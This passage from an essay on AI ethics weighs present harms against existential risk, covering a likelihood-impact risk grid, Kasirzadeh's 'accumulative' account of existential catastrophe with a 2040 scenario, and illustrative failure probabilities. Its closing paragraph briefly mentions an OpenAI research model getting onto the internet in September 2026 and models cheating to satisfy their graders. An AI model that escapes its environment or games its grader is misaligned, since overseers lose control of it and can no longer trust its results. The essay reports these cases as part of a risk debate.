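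Sætra and Danaher propose treating the dispute as ordinary risk management. They imagine a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another fears that the whole business will become unsustainable, and a sensible board plans for both. They place AI risks in a grid according to likelihood and impact. Extinction might be rated low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias very high in likelihood and lower in impact. People can then decide whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A government could therefore acknowledge the risk of extinction and still decide to tolerate it for now.

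This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that taking one risk seriously means ignoring another. It doesn't settle the dispute with Floridi, because the grid requires an estimate of likelihood, and he and his opponents disagree about that estimate. "Low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, and the first is ten million times the second. Sætra and Danaher also admit that the grid is unlikely to attract critics such as Bender and Gebru, who see the choice of which risks to discuss as a political act.

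Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects present harms and existential risk more closely. On the usual "decisive" view, an existential catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present harms from AI could worsen other existential risks.

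Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. People who trust nothing they read, for example, would struggle to agree on how to protect the power grid.

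Such connections can make it much more likely that several institutions fail together. Suppose that five institutions each have a 10% chance of failing in a given decade. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the institutions instead form a chain, where the first has a 10% chance of failing and each failure gives the next a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or one in 160. These numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh's story is not evidence that anything like it will happen. Societies have also recovered from very bad periods, so the hardest step to defend is the one from a severe crisis to a permanent one.

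Floridi has less reason than most to reject this kind of risk, because it requires only the misuse and overuse he already warns about, not superintelligence or understanding. He also calls climate change "our biggest existential threat", and it is a standard example of a danger that builds up from many small contributions. If ordinary harms can add up to an existential risk, then work on disinformation or surveillance reduces that risk, and the supposed competition between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk partly disappears.

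Only some of this work addresses both present harms and existential risk, however. Better privacy law would not have kept OpenAI's research model off the internet in September 2026, and a secure training environment does not help someone denied a loan by a biased program. The overlap is largest where the same fault causes both kinds of harm. A model that cheats to satisfy its grader is a nuisance to a programmer today, and the same behavior could be a serious danger in a more capable system, so research into why models cheat helps with both.
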